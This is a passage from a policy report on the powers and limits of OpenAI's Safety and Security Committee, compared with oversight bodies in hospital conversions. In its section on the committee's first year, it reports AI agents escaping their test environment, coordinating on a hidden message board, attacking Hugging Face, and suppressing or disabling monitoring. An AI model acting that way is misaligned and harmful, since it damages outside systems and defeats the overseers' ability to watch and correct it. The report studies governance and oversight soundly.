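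Neither document defines "safety and security". Whitmer thought the SSC could at least arguably decide for itself what falls within its remit. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, feared OpenAI would say that most business decisions, including when to release a model, aren't safety and security issues. Days after the closing, Kolter told the Associated Press that the remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025). His reading would include a chatbot that harms users' mental health as well as a model that helps someone build a weapon. But the chair's reading doesn't bind the PBC if its lawyers read the contract more narrowly.

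The definition also affects the PBC's directors, who must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. PBC directors normally balance the mission against other interests, but this rule expressly excludes stockholders' financial interests. This is probably the best answer to the problem of overlapping boards, because a director who sits on both has the same duty on each for safety questions and can vote to delay a profitable product without breaching any duty to investors. The two duties can still differ on anything the company treats as an ordinary business matter. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other conflicts between profit and mission, such as lobbying.

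The mission, much like CareFirst's, is also open to different readings. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and mentions safe development only among the things it "may" support. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. A director who wants to release a risky model can't cite the stock price, but can argue that people will benefit from having it sooner, or that a less careful competitor will otherwise take the lead.

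### Who pays for its staff and lawyers?

The PBC must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models, research and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the decision of the Foundation's board "shall control". The PBC cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

These terms are more generous than any the hospital bodies had. The Rochester foundation could claim up to $15,000 for advisers. The SSC could, in principle, have OpenAI's own engineers test a model for it, and the PBC could not refuse by calling the request unreasonable.

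But the right belongs to the Foundation, so if the PBC refused a request from the SSC, the committee would need the support of the Foundation's board. Eight of that board's nine directors at the closing were also directors of the PBC. The engineers would also still work for the company they were checking, and might worry that helping to stop a launch would hurt their careers.

The attorneys general did not require the SSC to have its own staff, budget or lawyer. Its four members serve part-time, and in November 2025 Whitmer thought it would be "a big failure mode" if they had to do the work without staff. Directors who sit on both boards must have yearly training on their separate duties. This raises a similar concern because the PBC's chief compliance officer gives the training, together with outside lawyers.

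OpenAI has published little of the paperwork that would fill the gaps in these answers.

| Document | What it should settle | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024 | The SSC's full powers, and whether the board can overrule it | Only the passage quoted in the memorandum |
| The contract between the Foundation and the PBC on the approval right | Which actions need approval, and what happens if the SSC does not act | No, but California's attorney general must receive a copy |
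| The support and services agreement | Which people, models and data the Foundation can demand | Not at the closing |
| The PBC's certificate of incorporation | The mission-only rule, the Class N rights and the removal of directors | Yes |

Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI for the resolution and the language of the approval contract in September 2026.

### Who can sue if the company ignores it?

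The California memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and the PBC is not a party. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes about it. If the PBC released a model that the SSC had ordered it to hold back, Bonta's clearest claim would be against the nonprofit, for failing to maintain the structure it had promised. The memorandum doesn't specify a remedy.

The Foundation could sue the PBC under their contract. But the Foundation's board would presumably have to authorise the suit, and most of its members would be suing a company they also direct. The memorandum does not give the SSC its own right to sue. It also lacks a clause like the one at Mission that let North Carolina sue in the successor foundation's name.

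Jennings can also sue the Foundation's directors if they breach their duty to its beneficiaries. This would cover a failure to use the SSC's powers as well as a failure by the PBC to comply with them. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that this duty partly makes up for the overlap between the boards.

Stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of a PBC can also sue its directors for neglecting the public purpose, and Whitmer thought the mission-only rule would improve their chances. Two percent of OpenAI was worth about $10 billion at the valuation used for the restructuring. Few holders of that much stock would want to sue to slow a launch, and Whitmer knew of no reported case in which stockholders had enforced a PBC's mission this way.

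None of these people can act on a problem they don't know about, and neither document creates an independent monitor. Senior PBC staff must meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The attorney general did not require meetings with the SSC, or a report when the SSC orders a delay. The PBC must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, but the memorandum doesn't require the report to cover the SSC's decisions.

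### When do its powers end?

The SSC's powers have no expiry date, and both sides must agree in writing to terminate the memorandum. OpenAI therefore cannot wait for these powers to lapse, as HCA can with its ten-year promises in North Carolina.

The SSC's powers could still shrink. The Foundation must give California's attorney general "advance notice" of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days. A promise that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases should prevent the board from abolishing that power, but it offers less protection against smaller changes, such as a new voting rule. OpenAI must send the attorney general amendments to the approval contract "promptly", which could mean after they take effect.

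Four other changes require 21 days' notice: a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, a reduction in the Class N rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review them at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. Oddly, California secured longer and better-defined notice of an office move than of a change to the SSC's powers. Obsolete reported that OpenAI executives had told The Wall Street Journal the company might leave the state if the restructuring failed, though Altman said he had told Bonta it would not.

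The Foundation has control through its Class N stock only while it keeps the shares, and its board alone decides whether to give them up. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted the Foundation to give up the shares. Doing so would probably count as a change of control and trigger the 21-day notice. The attorney general would then have to persuade a court that the directors were betraying the mission.

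### The case for the deal and the case against it

The attorneys general could point out that the December 2024 plan was much worse for the nonprofit, which would have had no say over the PBC's safety decisions. The states would also have lost most of their influence over the business, because that influence depends on the nonprofit's control. Jennings said she aimed to put safety ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control and get it a fair financial deal. She described the result as "a governance structure going forward that requires primacy for safety and security".

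OpenAI's argument was mainly about money. Obsolete reported that the company had told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit structure. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, argued that the company's success would now pay for the Foundation's charitable work, beginning with a $25 billion commitment. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, also called the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". No regulator required the Long-Term Benefit Trust at its rival Anthropic, whereas OpenAI can at least claim that public officials have a written agreement to enforce.

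Some critics of the deal thought its safety provisions were fairly good. Mowshowitz, who considered the financial terms theft from the public, wrote that the provisions on control were "about as good as one can hope for" once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but a significant downgrade from the earlier structure, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business. Whitmer acknowledged the argument that the nonprofit's old control existed mostly in theory and that narrower powers might work better now that two attorneys general were watching.

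The more serious criticism is about the people who hold the powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Mowshowitz believed Altman had effectively captured the board. The attorneys general required most PBC directors to be independent, but let the PBC's board judge whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Obsolete noted possible conflicts for three directors whose businesses buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. One of them, D'Angelo, sits on the SSC.

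These criticisms seem stronger than the complaints about wording. Determined members can claim considerable authority for a committee with loosely defined powers, and the text gives them a respectable basis for doing so. But the attorneys general can't easily force a reluctant committee to act, because they would first have to learn what it knew and then prove that its decision was a breach of duty.

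The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. Besides its shares, it received a warrant that entitles it to more if the PBC's share price is over ten times higher after 15 years, which would require growth of about 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain worried that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The mission-only rule forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests in those decisions, but the Foundation is a stockholder whose money pays for charitable work. A director could therefore see a higher share price as part of the mission.

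## OpenAI's committee in its first year

OpenAI says little in public about what the SSC does. Most of what outsiders know comes from the sworn testimony of the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk challenged the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Six months later, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, California sued both the PBC and the Foundation.

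### Two formal requests for delay

According to the trial transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying the model, and that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, also reported the formal delays.

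Neither account gives the dates, the names of the models or the length of the delays. The SSC had held its powers since September 2024, so the two requests could have come at any time in the 20 months before Kolter testified. About 13 of those months preceded the October 2025 restructuring. If each request was equally likely to come in any month, there is roughly a 90 percent chance that at least one came before the restructuring, and about a 40 percent chance that both did. These estimates are crude because OpenAI did not release models at a steady rate.

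Not For Private Gain relies on this testimony to rate OpenAI "compliant" with the condition that lets the SSC halt releases. The rating goes a little further than the evidence, since the condition did not exist before October 2025. But the committee's approval right has to match earlier practice, so it could still cite a delay from before the restructuring as precedent if the PBC ever disputed that right.

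Kolter's remark about data may matter more than the two formal requests. The memorandum left unclear whether a launch needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee stops it. Kolter's account suggests that, at least in practice, OpenAI waits for the committee's approval before a launch.

The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept. Kolter was also testifying in a case where OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its nonprofit had real authority. He was under oath, and there is no particular reason to doubt him, but he did not describe any disagreement with the company that the committee won.

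### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face intrusion

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were running as agents, software that carries out tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

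The ten weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, when its staff saw several warning signs, are a better test of oversight than the attack, which was too quick for a part-time committee to stop. Not For Private Gain assembled most of this timeline from OpenAI's own reports and from press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been working separately exchange messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team notices this in May but does not understand its significance. |
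| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advise that stopping the evaluation "was not required". |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack. Only afterwards does OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role in the attack. |
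| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research groups publish an investigation of the agents' behaviour. |

The agents happened to start using the message board on the day Kolter testified. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning had not run on these evaluations.

It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the message board, the June warning or the server crash. The committee's best chance to intervene was probably between 27 June and 7 July, when OpenAI had linked the suspicious activity to the evaluation and had to decide whether to resume testing. Either the committee knew and apparently let the testing continue, or it didn't know and its right to information failed to keep it informed at an important moment.

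The second possibility seems more likely. Kolter is entitled to what the PBC tells its directors, but the staff who handled the June warning did not think it serious enough to stop the evaluation and may well not have told the directors. If so, the PBC withheld nothing that the memorandum required it to share. One OpenAI employee told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A safety committee should hear about a pattern like that, even though it can't review every suspicious event at a large company.

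The intrusion also happened during testing, which the SSC oversees. Halting a release would not have helped, because these models were still experimental. The committee would instead have had to order better monitoring or a pause in the evaluations.

OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. This role was awkward because the committee was already responsible for reviewing the testing practices under investigation, so a thorough inquiry would also have to cover what its own members had known. The committee does not appear to have published any findings of its own.

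### Who held back the Astra models

OpenAI's next large model, Astra, raised the question of who decides when a model is safe enough to release. On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra might have a critical level of cybersecurity capability. On 18 August it said that it had paused many training and evaluation workloads until they met a stricter security standard. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

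OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated at that level.

OpenAI decides when models are safe to release under its Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025. The framework contained no safeguards for models at the critical level because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI designated Astra as critical before writing these safeguards. The company had promised an update to the framework on 18 August, after the Hugging Face incident. Reviewing such a framework is the committee's job, but there is no public record of the committee asking for an earlier update.

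OpenAI's published framework also predates the restructuring, so it does not mention that the nonprofit's committee, the SSC, can require safety measures or stop a deployment. It assigns judgements about risk thresholds and safeguards to a Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra. In September it decided not to release a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). CBS News described the decision as the company's. On 25 September OpenAI also announced a pause in training its most capable models, and the pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

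The SSC's part in these decisions isn't known. If the practice Kolter described continued, the committee reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release and was satisfied, perhaps after asking for changes. With GPT-6.1, the committee may have demanded the delay, or executives may have decided on it themselves and told the committee afterwards. Executives may also have acted because they expected the committee to object, in which case its power affected the decision without leaving a record. Without more information, the delay is evidence that OpenAI was willing to hold back a model that autumn, but not that the SSC made it do so.

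### Paul Christiano joins the board

The attorneys general had required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but put both on the PBC's board as well. Both companies are OpenAI customers.

On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, to the Foundation's board and the SSC. He does not sit on the PBC's board, so his appointment met the condition about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which advocates published a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement "but not the intent". It suggested that the timing was a public relations move after the uproar over safety.

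A company that wanted a quiet committee would have been unlikely to choose someone with Christiano's views. On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) estimated in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI was 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He said the numbers were meant to communicate his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. His main worry was that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve very rapidly before anyone knew how to control them.

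He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that developers could slow down where necessary, and that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also said the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify little of what the SSC does, so it does poorly by that standard.

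Christiano's appointment changed the numbers on the committee more than on the board.

| | At the closing, October 2025 | After 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation directors | 9 | 11 |
| Those who serve only on the Foundation's board | 1 | 2 |
| SSC members | 4 | 5, if the original four all remain |
| Those who serve only on the Foundation's board | 1 | 2 |

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still help run the company that the Foundation controls, as do three of the SSC's five members. OpenAI hasn't published the committee's voting rule. If ordering a halt takes a majority of all members, Kolter used to need the votes of two of the three members who also sat on the PBC's board, while he and Christiano together now need only one.

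One of those three, Adam D'Angelo, has another possible conflict. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from the Musk trial that he personally held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract to supply OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Cerebras therefore benefits if OpenAI keeps growing quickly. The shareholding doesn't show that D'Angelo has ever voted to protect his investment, but he could cast the deciding vote on whether to delay a model.

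### Five part-time members and the company's staff

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The people it announced were hired mainly to make grants or run the organisation. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, for example, leads its grants on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen leads its work on life sciences. As of September the Foundation had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any employee assigned to help it oversee the PBC.

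The *OpenAI Report Card* asserts that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly, but the California Attorney General required only that the PBC supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. *Not For Private Gain* is more careful and calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that broader obligation. Noncompliance is hard to prove because the Foundation might never have asked for help, in which case the PBC has kept its promise even though the committee still has no staff.

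The committee can draw on the company's employees. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the PBC must give the Foundation access to them. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. They include a team that trains models to follow human values, another that works on guardrails and evaluations, and the preparedness team, which applies the framework for dangerous capabilities. These people know far more about the models than a small outside staff could.

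But OpenAI can also reorganise its safety teams. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The *OpenAI Report Card* presents the team's dissolution as fact, which is too strong given the dispute. The head of safety systems also announced his departure days before the intrusion. A committee that depends on these teams could lose much of its information if OpenAI reorganised them, and neither attorney general required OpenAI to consult the committee first.

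Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the Musk trial that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe the SSC. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop the PBC from releasing a model.

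### The missing report and the planned share sale

As of September 2026 the PBC had not published its first yearly report on the mission, though the Not For Private Gain coalition expected it soon. It isn't clear whether the report has appeared since. The report doesn't have to cover the SSC, but the PBC could easily use it to give the dates of the two formal delays and explain what the committee knew before the Hugging Face intrusion. The coalition asked for both, and also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

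OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. Its chief financial officer told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control through its Class N stock, and the SSC's approval right is in a contract that can stay in force. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both will continue after the listing.

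The Foundation's ordinary shareholding is already shrinking. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26 to about 22.3 percent. Removing PBC directors against the Foundation's opposition would then take about 86 percent of the other stockholders' shares, down from 90 percent. The threshold is still very high, but each new sale of shares lowers it.

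Before the share sale, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance protects those assets from conflicts of interest, according to an Economic Security Project press release. Such a review would be most useful before the sale, while OpenAI still wants California's goodwill. After the sale, changing the governance structure would also affect public investors who bought shares on the existing terms.

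### California sues without relying on the memorandum

Bonta began investigating OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, which would also hear a dispute about the memorandum.

*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites in its caption the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance statute, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper monitoring. The complaint does not present the case as a breach of the memorandum, so Bonta doesn't need to prove that OpenAI broke it, but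 the memorandum could still become evidence, for instance of what OpenAI had promised.

Bonta has good reason to sue under the two statutes, because they let him pursue both organisations, including the PBC, which ran the tests but is not a party to the memorandum. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 testing incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. A court could find many more violations, but the orders would probably still matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

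OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The quarterly meetings with PBC staff that the memorandum requires evidently did not give Bonta the information he wanted, since he had to subpoena it.

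The complaint's opening paragraphs blame the attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, but they don't mention the SSC. They do quote one of its members, Christiano, without naming him. To show that the danger is urgent, the state attributes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to "current and former employees", but the wording comes from Christiano's statement of 9 September. He is a director of the Foundation, so the state is using his words against an organisation he helps govern.

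OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He cited detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office.

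Pusateri has a point about the other companies. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and four days before Bonta sued, several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant. Tyler Whitmer, who helped write Not For Private Gain's reports on the SSC, is one of the lawyers. But Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's incident was the most serious, partly because so many agents coordinated and partly because OpenAI had noticed the problem early and failed to fix it.

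## What decided whether these bodies kept authority, and what that predicts for OpenAI

The table applies the six questions to each body. "Unclear" means that public documents do not settle the point.

| Body | Who appoints and removes it | What it must learn from the owner | What needs its consent | Who pays for its advice | Who can sue | When its powers end | What happened when owner and body disagreed |
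|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission advisory boards, after HCA's 2019 purchase | HCA and Dogwood, half each | Requests for consent | Ending listed services early; closing a local hospital | Unclear | Dogwood, or the state in its name | After ten years, though Asheville keeps a weaker right | No sign that HCA asked for a vote; the state sued over emergency and cancer care |
| CharterCARE's half of the seats, with a 15 percent stake | The nonprofit, later its receiver | The company's books | Anything needing a board majority | The nonprofit; no budget for directors | The nonprofit | No end date | Prospect withheld records, then bought out the seats |
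| Frisbie advisory board in Rochester | HCA and the foundation, half each | A yearly compliance report | Changes to HCA's promises | HCA, up to $15,000 | The foundation, mostly by arbitration | Service promises last five years | HCA declared a contingency and closed the maternity unit |
| Catholic Medical Center trustees | HCA has authority over them; the bishop nominates three | Budgets and quality of care | Nothing | HCA, up to $15,000 | The state and the foundation | Service promises last ten years | No known dispute yet |
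| Bishop of Manchester, at the same hospital | The Church | Changes to religious policy | Religious policy and the mission executive | The diocese | The bishop can end the agreement | Unclear | No known dispute yet |
| St. David's half of a partnership board with HCA | The nonprofit | Budgets and charity care reports | Budgets, large loans, a new chief executive | The nonprofit, from its profits | The nonprofit | With the partnership | No public fight; charity care reports were missing until a tax audit |
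| Redlands nonprofit's half of a surgery centre's directors | The nonprofit | Unclear | Anything needing a board majority | Unclear | Arbitrators handled most deadlocks | With the partnership | Its directors blocked three changes |
| St. Francis local board in Los Angeles County | Mostly the hospital, it seems; the county names one | Staffing and service documents; 60 days' notice | Nothing since 2020 | Unclear | The state | After ten years | No disagreement on record |
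| New Jersey advisory groups | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing | Unclear | The state can act on the licence | Unclear | No disagreement on record |
| Connecticut's one community vote | Unclear | Board papers | Nothing by itself | Unclear | The state | Unclear | Services ended; the state required public notice five years later |
| Archdiocese of Boston, with Steward | The Church | Unclear | Any departure from its reading of the Directives | The archdiocese | The archdiocese | When either side left | No public fight; the agreement failed in bankruptcy |
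| CareFirst's mission committee | The company's board, within state rules | Unclear | Nothing on record | Unclear | The insurance commissioner could intervene | No end date | Outsiders settled the disputes over pay and surplus |
| OpenAI's SSC | The Foundation's board | What the PBC tells its directors | PBC actions on safety and security | The PBC supplies resources; no separate budget | The attorneys general and the Foundation | No end date | Two formal delays, with no pushback according to its chair |

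Redlands is the only hospital venture in this report where members of a local body are recorded as voting down something the owner wanted, and a court still found that the nonprofit had ceded control. The Boston archdiocese forced its hospitals out of a joint venture in 2009, but that was before Steward bought them. If the chair's testimony is right, the SSC has already used its authority more visibly than most of the hospital bodies ever did.

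### Testing the explanations

A right to consent to a named decision did little when the owner could decide for itself that consent wasn't needed. HCA maintained that it didn't need consent in Asheville because it had discontinued nothing, and in Rochester because it had declared a contingency. Steward couldn't do this, because the archdiocese had the final word on what the Directives meant. St. David's has a different advantage, in that its partnership needs a budget every year and HCA can't pass one alone.

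Prospect's refusal to share its accounts is the best evidence that these bodies need information. Without the accounts, the Rhode Island nonprofit could not check the promised investment or value its stake. But information was not enough in Rochester, where the foundation received HCA's notice in time to object and the maternity unit still closed.

The evidence on whether money helped these bodies keep authority is mixed. The new CharterCARE directors had to ask a receiver to pay their lawyer, while St. David's Foundation employs its own. But Dogwood had the proceeds of the Mission sale and still left it to the state to sue, so a body that can afford to fight may still choose not to.

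Whether an outside party could sue explains more of the last column than any other factor. State officials or receivers were involved in nearly every case in which an owner had to pay, produce documents or answer to a judge. But they usually got involved late, and what they won often went to someone other than the local body, such as the money for Rochester's foundation and the settlement for Rhode Island's pensioners. The right to sue makes it harder for an owner to ignore its promises, but it gives the local body little authority of its own.

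Ownership is a weak predictor of which bodies kept authority. St. David's and the Rhode Island nonprofit both had a stake and half the board seats, but only St. David's kept its authority. It had a much larger share of a profitable business, and it could use some powers without HCA's votes. The Rhode Island hospitals lost money every year and depended on Prospect for cash.

Some cases do not fit this pattern. Daniel Freeman had no standing body in 2002, only a duty to consult, yet California's attorney general still delayed the closure. St. David's appears to have had the strongest formal powers, but it did not use the easiest one, demanding a yearly report on charity care. The Boston agreement lasted 14 years, perhaps because Steward seldom wanted to do anything it prohibited.

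At most, the cases support the view that a body seems likely to keep its authority if the owner regularly needs its agreement, cannot decide alone that the requirement doesn't apply, and expects a lawsuit if it goes ahead without it. St. David's probably came closest to meeting all three conditions.

### Local boards lose authority without a sale too

Profit can't be the whole explanation, because nonprofit hospital systems have also been moving power away from their local boards. In the survey behind the Governance Institute's *Think Bold* (2023), 33 percent of systems had local boards that could only advise, up from 18 percent in 2021. The share whose local boards had fiduciary responsibilities fell from 46 to 31 percent. The chart lists 113 systems, but its percentages suggest that only about 77 answered, so part of the change may reflect which systems replied.

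The longer trend is similar. In 2015, 12.5 percent of responding subsidiary hospitals said the parent system set their strategic goals. In 2023, 51.4 percent did, which works out at 19 of 37 hospitals. The Governance Institute (2016) had already described parent boards taking over audits, strategy and executive pay. Local boards have mostly kept work closer to patient care. All the fiduciary boards in the 2023 survey still decided which doctors could practise at their hospitals, compared with 19 percent of the advisory boards.

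Local boards have also gained members who cannot vote. The American Hospital Association's *National Health Care Governance Survey Report* (2019) is based on responses from 1,316 chief executives, about 26 percent of those surveyed. Boards of hospitals within systems had an average of three non-voting members in 2018, up from one in 2014. The average size of these boards rose from 13 to 16 over the same period, so non-voting members may account for much of the growth.

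These surveys show a general drift towards central control, but they can't show whether for-profit buyers go further. Investor-owned hospitals made up 27 percent of American hospitals but only 10 percent of the association's respondents, and the Governance Institute mainly serves nonprofits. The association's survey also relied on chief executives, who may see their boards differently from the people who sit on them.

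There is a serious case for that drift. Orlikoff (2024) writes in *Subsidiary Boards* that systems often keep local boards for political reasons, so that people who governed the organisations before they merged still have a seat. He advises systems to write down, for every decision, whether a board approves it, recommends it, must be consulted on it or is only told about it. In his experience, when boards demand information beyond their assigned role, decisions slow down and boards come into conflict, sometimes in court. Orlikoff is a governance consultant and supports his argument with examples rather than data.

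His advice makes sense for a board that shares its parent's aims. But a body meant to check an owner needs some information about matters outside its formal powers to notice when the owner has bypassed those powers. An Asheville board that received papers only on proposed closures would have learned nothing about nurse staffing.

Local boards can still be an obstacle. Executives at one system described in *Understanding U.S. Health Systems* wanted to stop a service at one hospital, but its community board wanted to be sure that local people would be well served. The executives said that the need for local input can complicate big decisions, not that a board can prevent them.

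There is less evidence on how often buyers keep their promises after a conversion. Montague and colleagues reviewed the conditions that officials imposed, but their review can't be used to calculate how often buyers complied. Monitors have reached different conclusions even about a single hospital. Mission's first monitor found HCA compliant, but the next monitor's findings helped persuade Dogwood that HCA might not be.

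### What a dozen cases can't settle

Twelve bodies are too few to separate five explanations, especially when several explanations apply to the same body. HCA was the owner or partner in five rows and Prospect in at least two, so the table may partly describe how two companies behave. The cases are also unevenly documented, because a lawsuit produces testimony and emails, while an advisory board can talk a manager out of a bad idea without leaving any public record.

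A veto that works perfectly can look the same as an inactive board, because the owner never proposes what the board would refuse and no votes take place. One way to distinguish the two is to compare what an owner did when it needed consent with what it did when it didn't. HCA closed Asheville Specialty Hospital, which its contract allowed without a vote, and kept open the five small hospitals whose closure needed two consents. This is some evidence that the consent requirement deterred closures, but HCA had other reasons to keep the small hospitals open, and a specialty hospital is a different business from a town's only emergency room.

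The lack of recorded victories is therefore only moderate evidence against these bodies. It is stronger evidence where the owner plainly did something the body existed to discuss and no objection from the body became public, as in Rochester and at Rockville in Connecticut.

### Where OpenAI's committee is stronger, and where it is weaker

None of the hospital bodies ranked above the hospital's owner, but the SSC belongs to the Foundation, which appoints every director of the company the SSC oversees. The overlap between the two boards removes much of this advantage in practice. Still, if the Foundation's board came to oppose the company's management, it could start replacing PBC directors without first going to court, a power that no hospital nonprofit in the table had.

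A release is also much easier to veto than a decline in nursing, because a launch has a date and everyone can tell whether it has happened. OpenAI releases models often, so managers who ignored the committee in March might need its approval again in June. These approvals resemble the yearly budget in Austin more than the once-in-a-decade closure votes in North Carolina.

The consequences of refusing differ too. Many of the hospitals were losing money, so a local body that opposed the owner had to consider that the hospital might close and the town might lose its emergency room. If OpenAI's safety committee delays a model, the company loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors.

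Other differences make the committee's task harder. Most importantly, a power to stop launches does nothing about dangers that may arise before there is anything to release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. According to Boone, California's complaint also cites OpenAI's report, from early October 2026, that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

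Events may also move too fast for part-time directors. Prime took three months to close Centinela's maternity unit, while the attack on Hugging Face took about two and a half days. Christiano noted in September that OpenAI had predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years. A committee that met once a quarter would meet six times in 18 months.

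Hospital owners knew what was happening in their buildings. HCA, for example, could count the nurses on a shift, even if it preferred not to publish the number. But OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the July attack, as Not For Private Gain reported. Its managers therefore could not have told the committee in time, even if they had been completely candid.

The public can also see less at OpenAI than it could in Asheville, where patients, ambulance crews and more than 100 doctors could describe what had gone wrong. At OpenAI, the witnesses are mostly employees. Three safety researchers whom the company had fired wrote to the SSC that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and call open disagreement an essential safety mechanism. This is their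 side of a dispute, but two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and the committee would want to hear from people like them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The hospital cases therefore probably understate the committee's power over launches and overstate what it can do about training, testing and internal use.

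### Predictions

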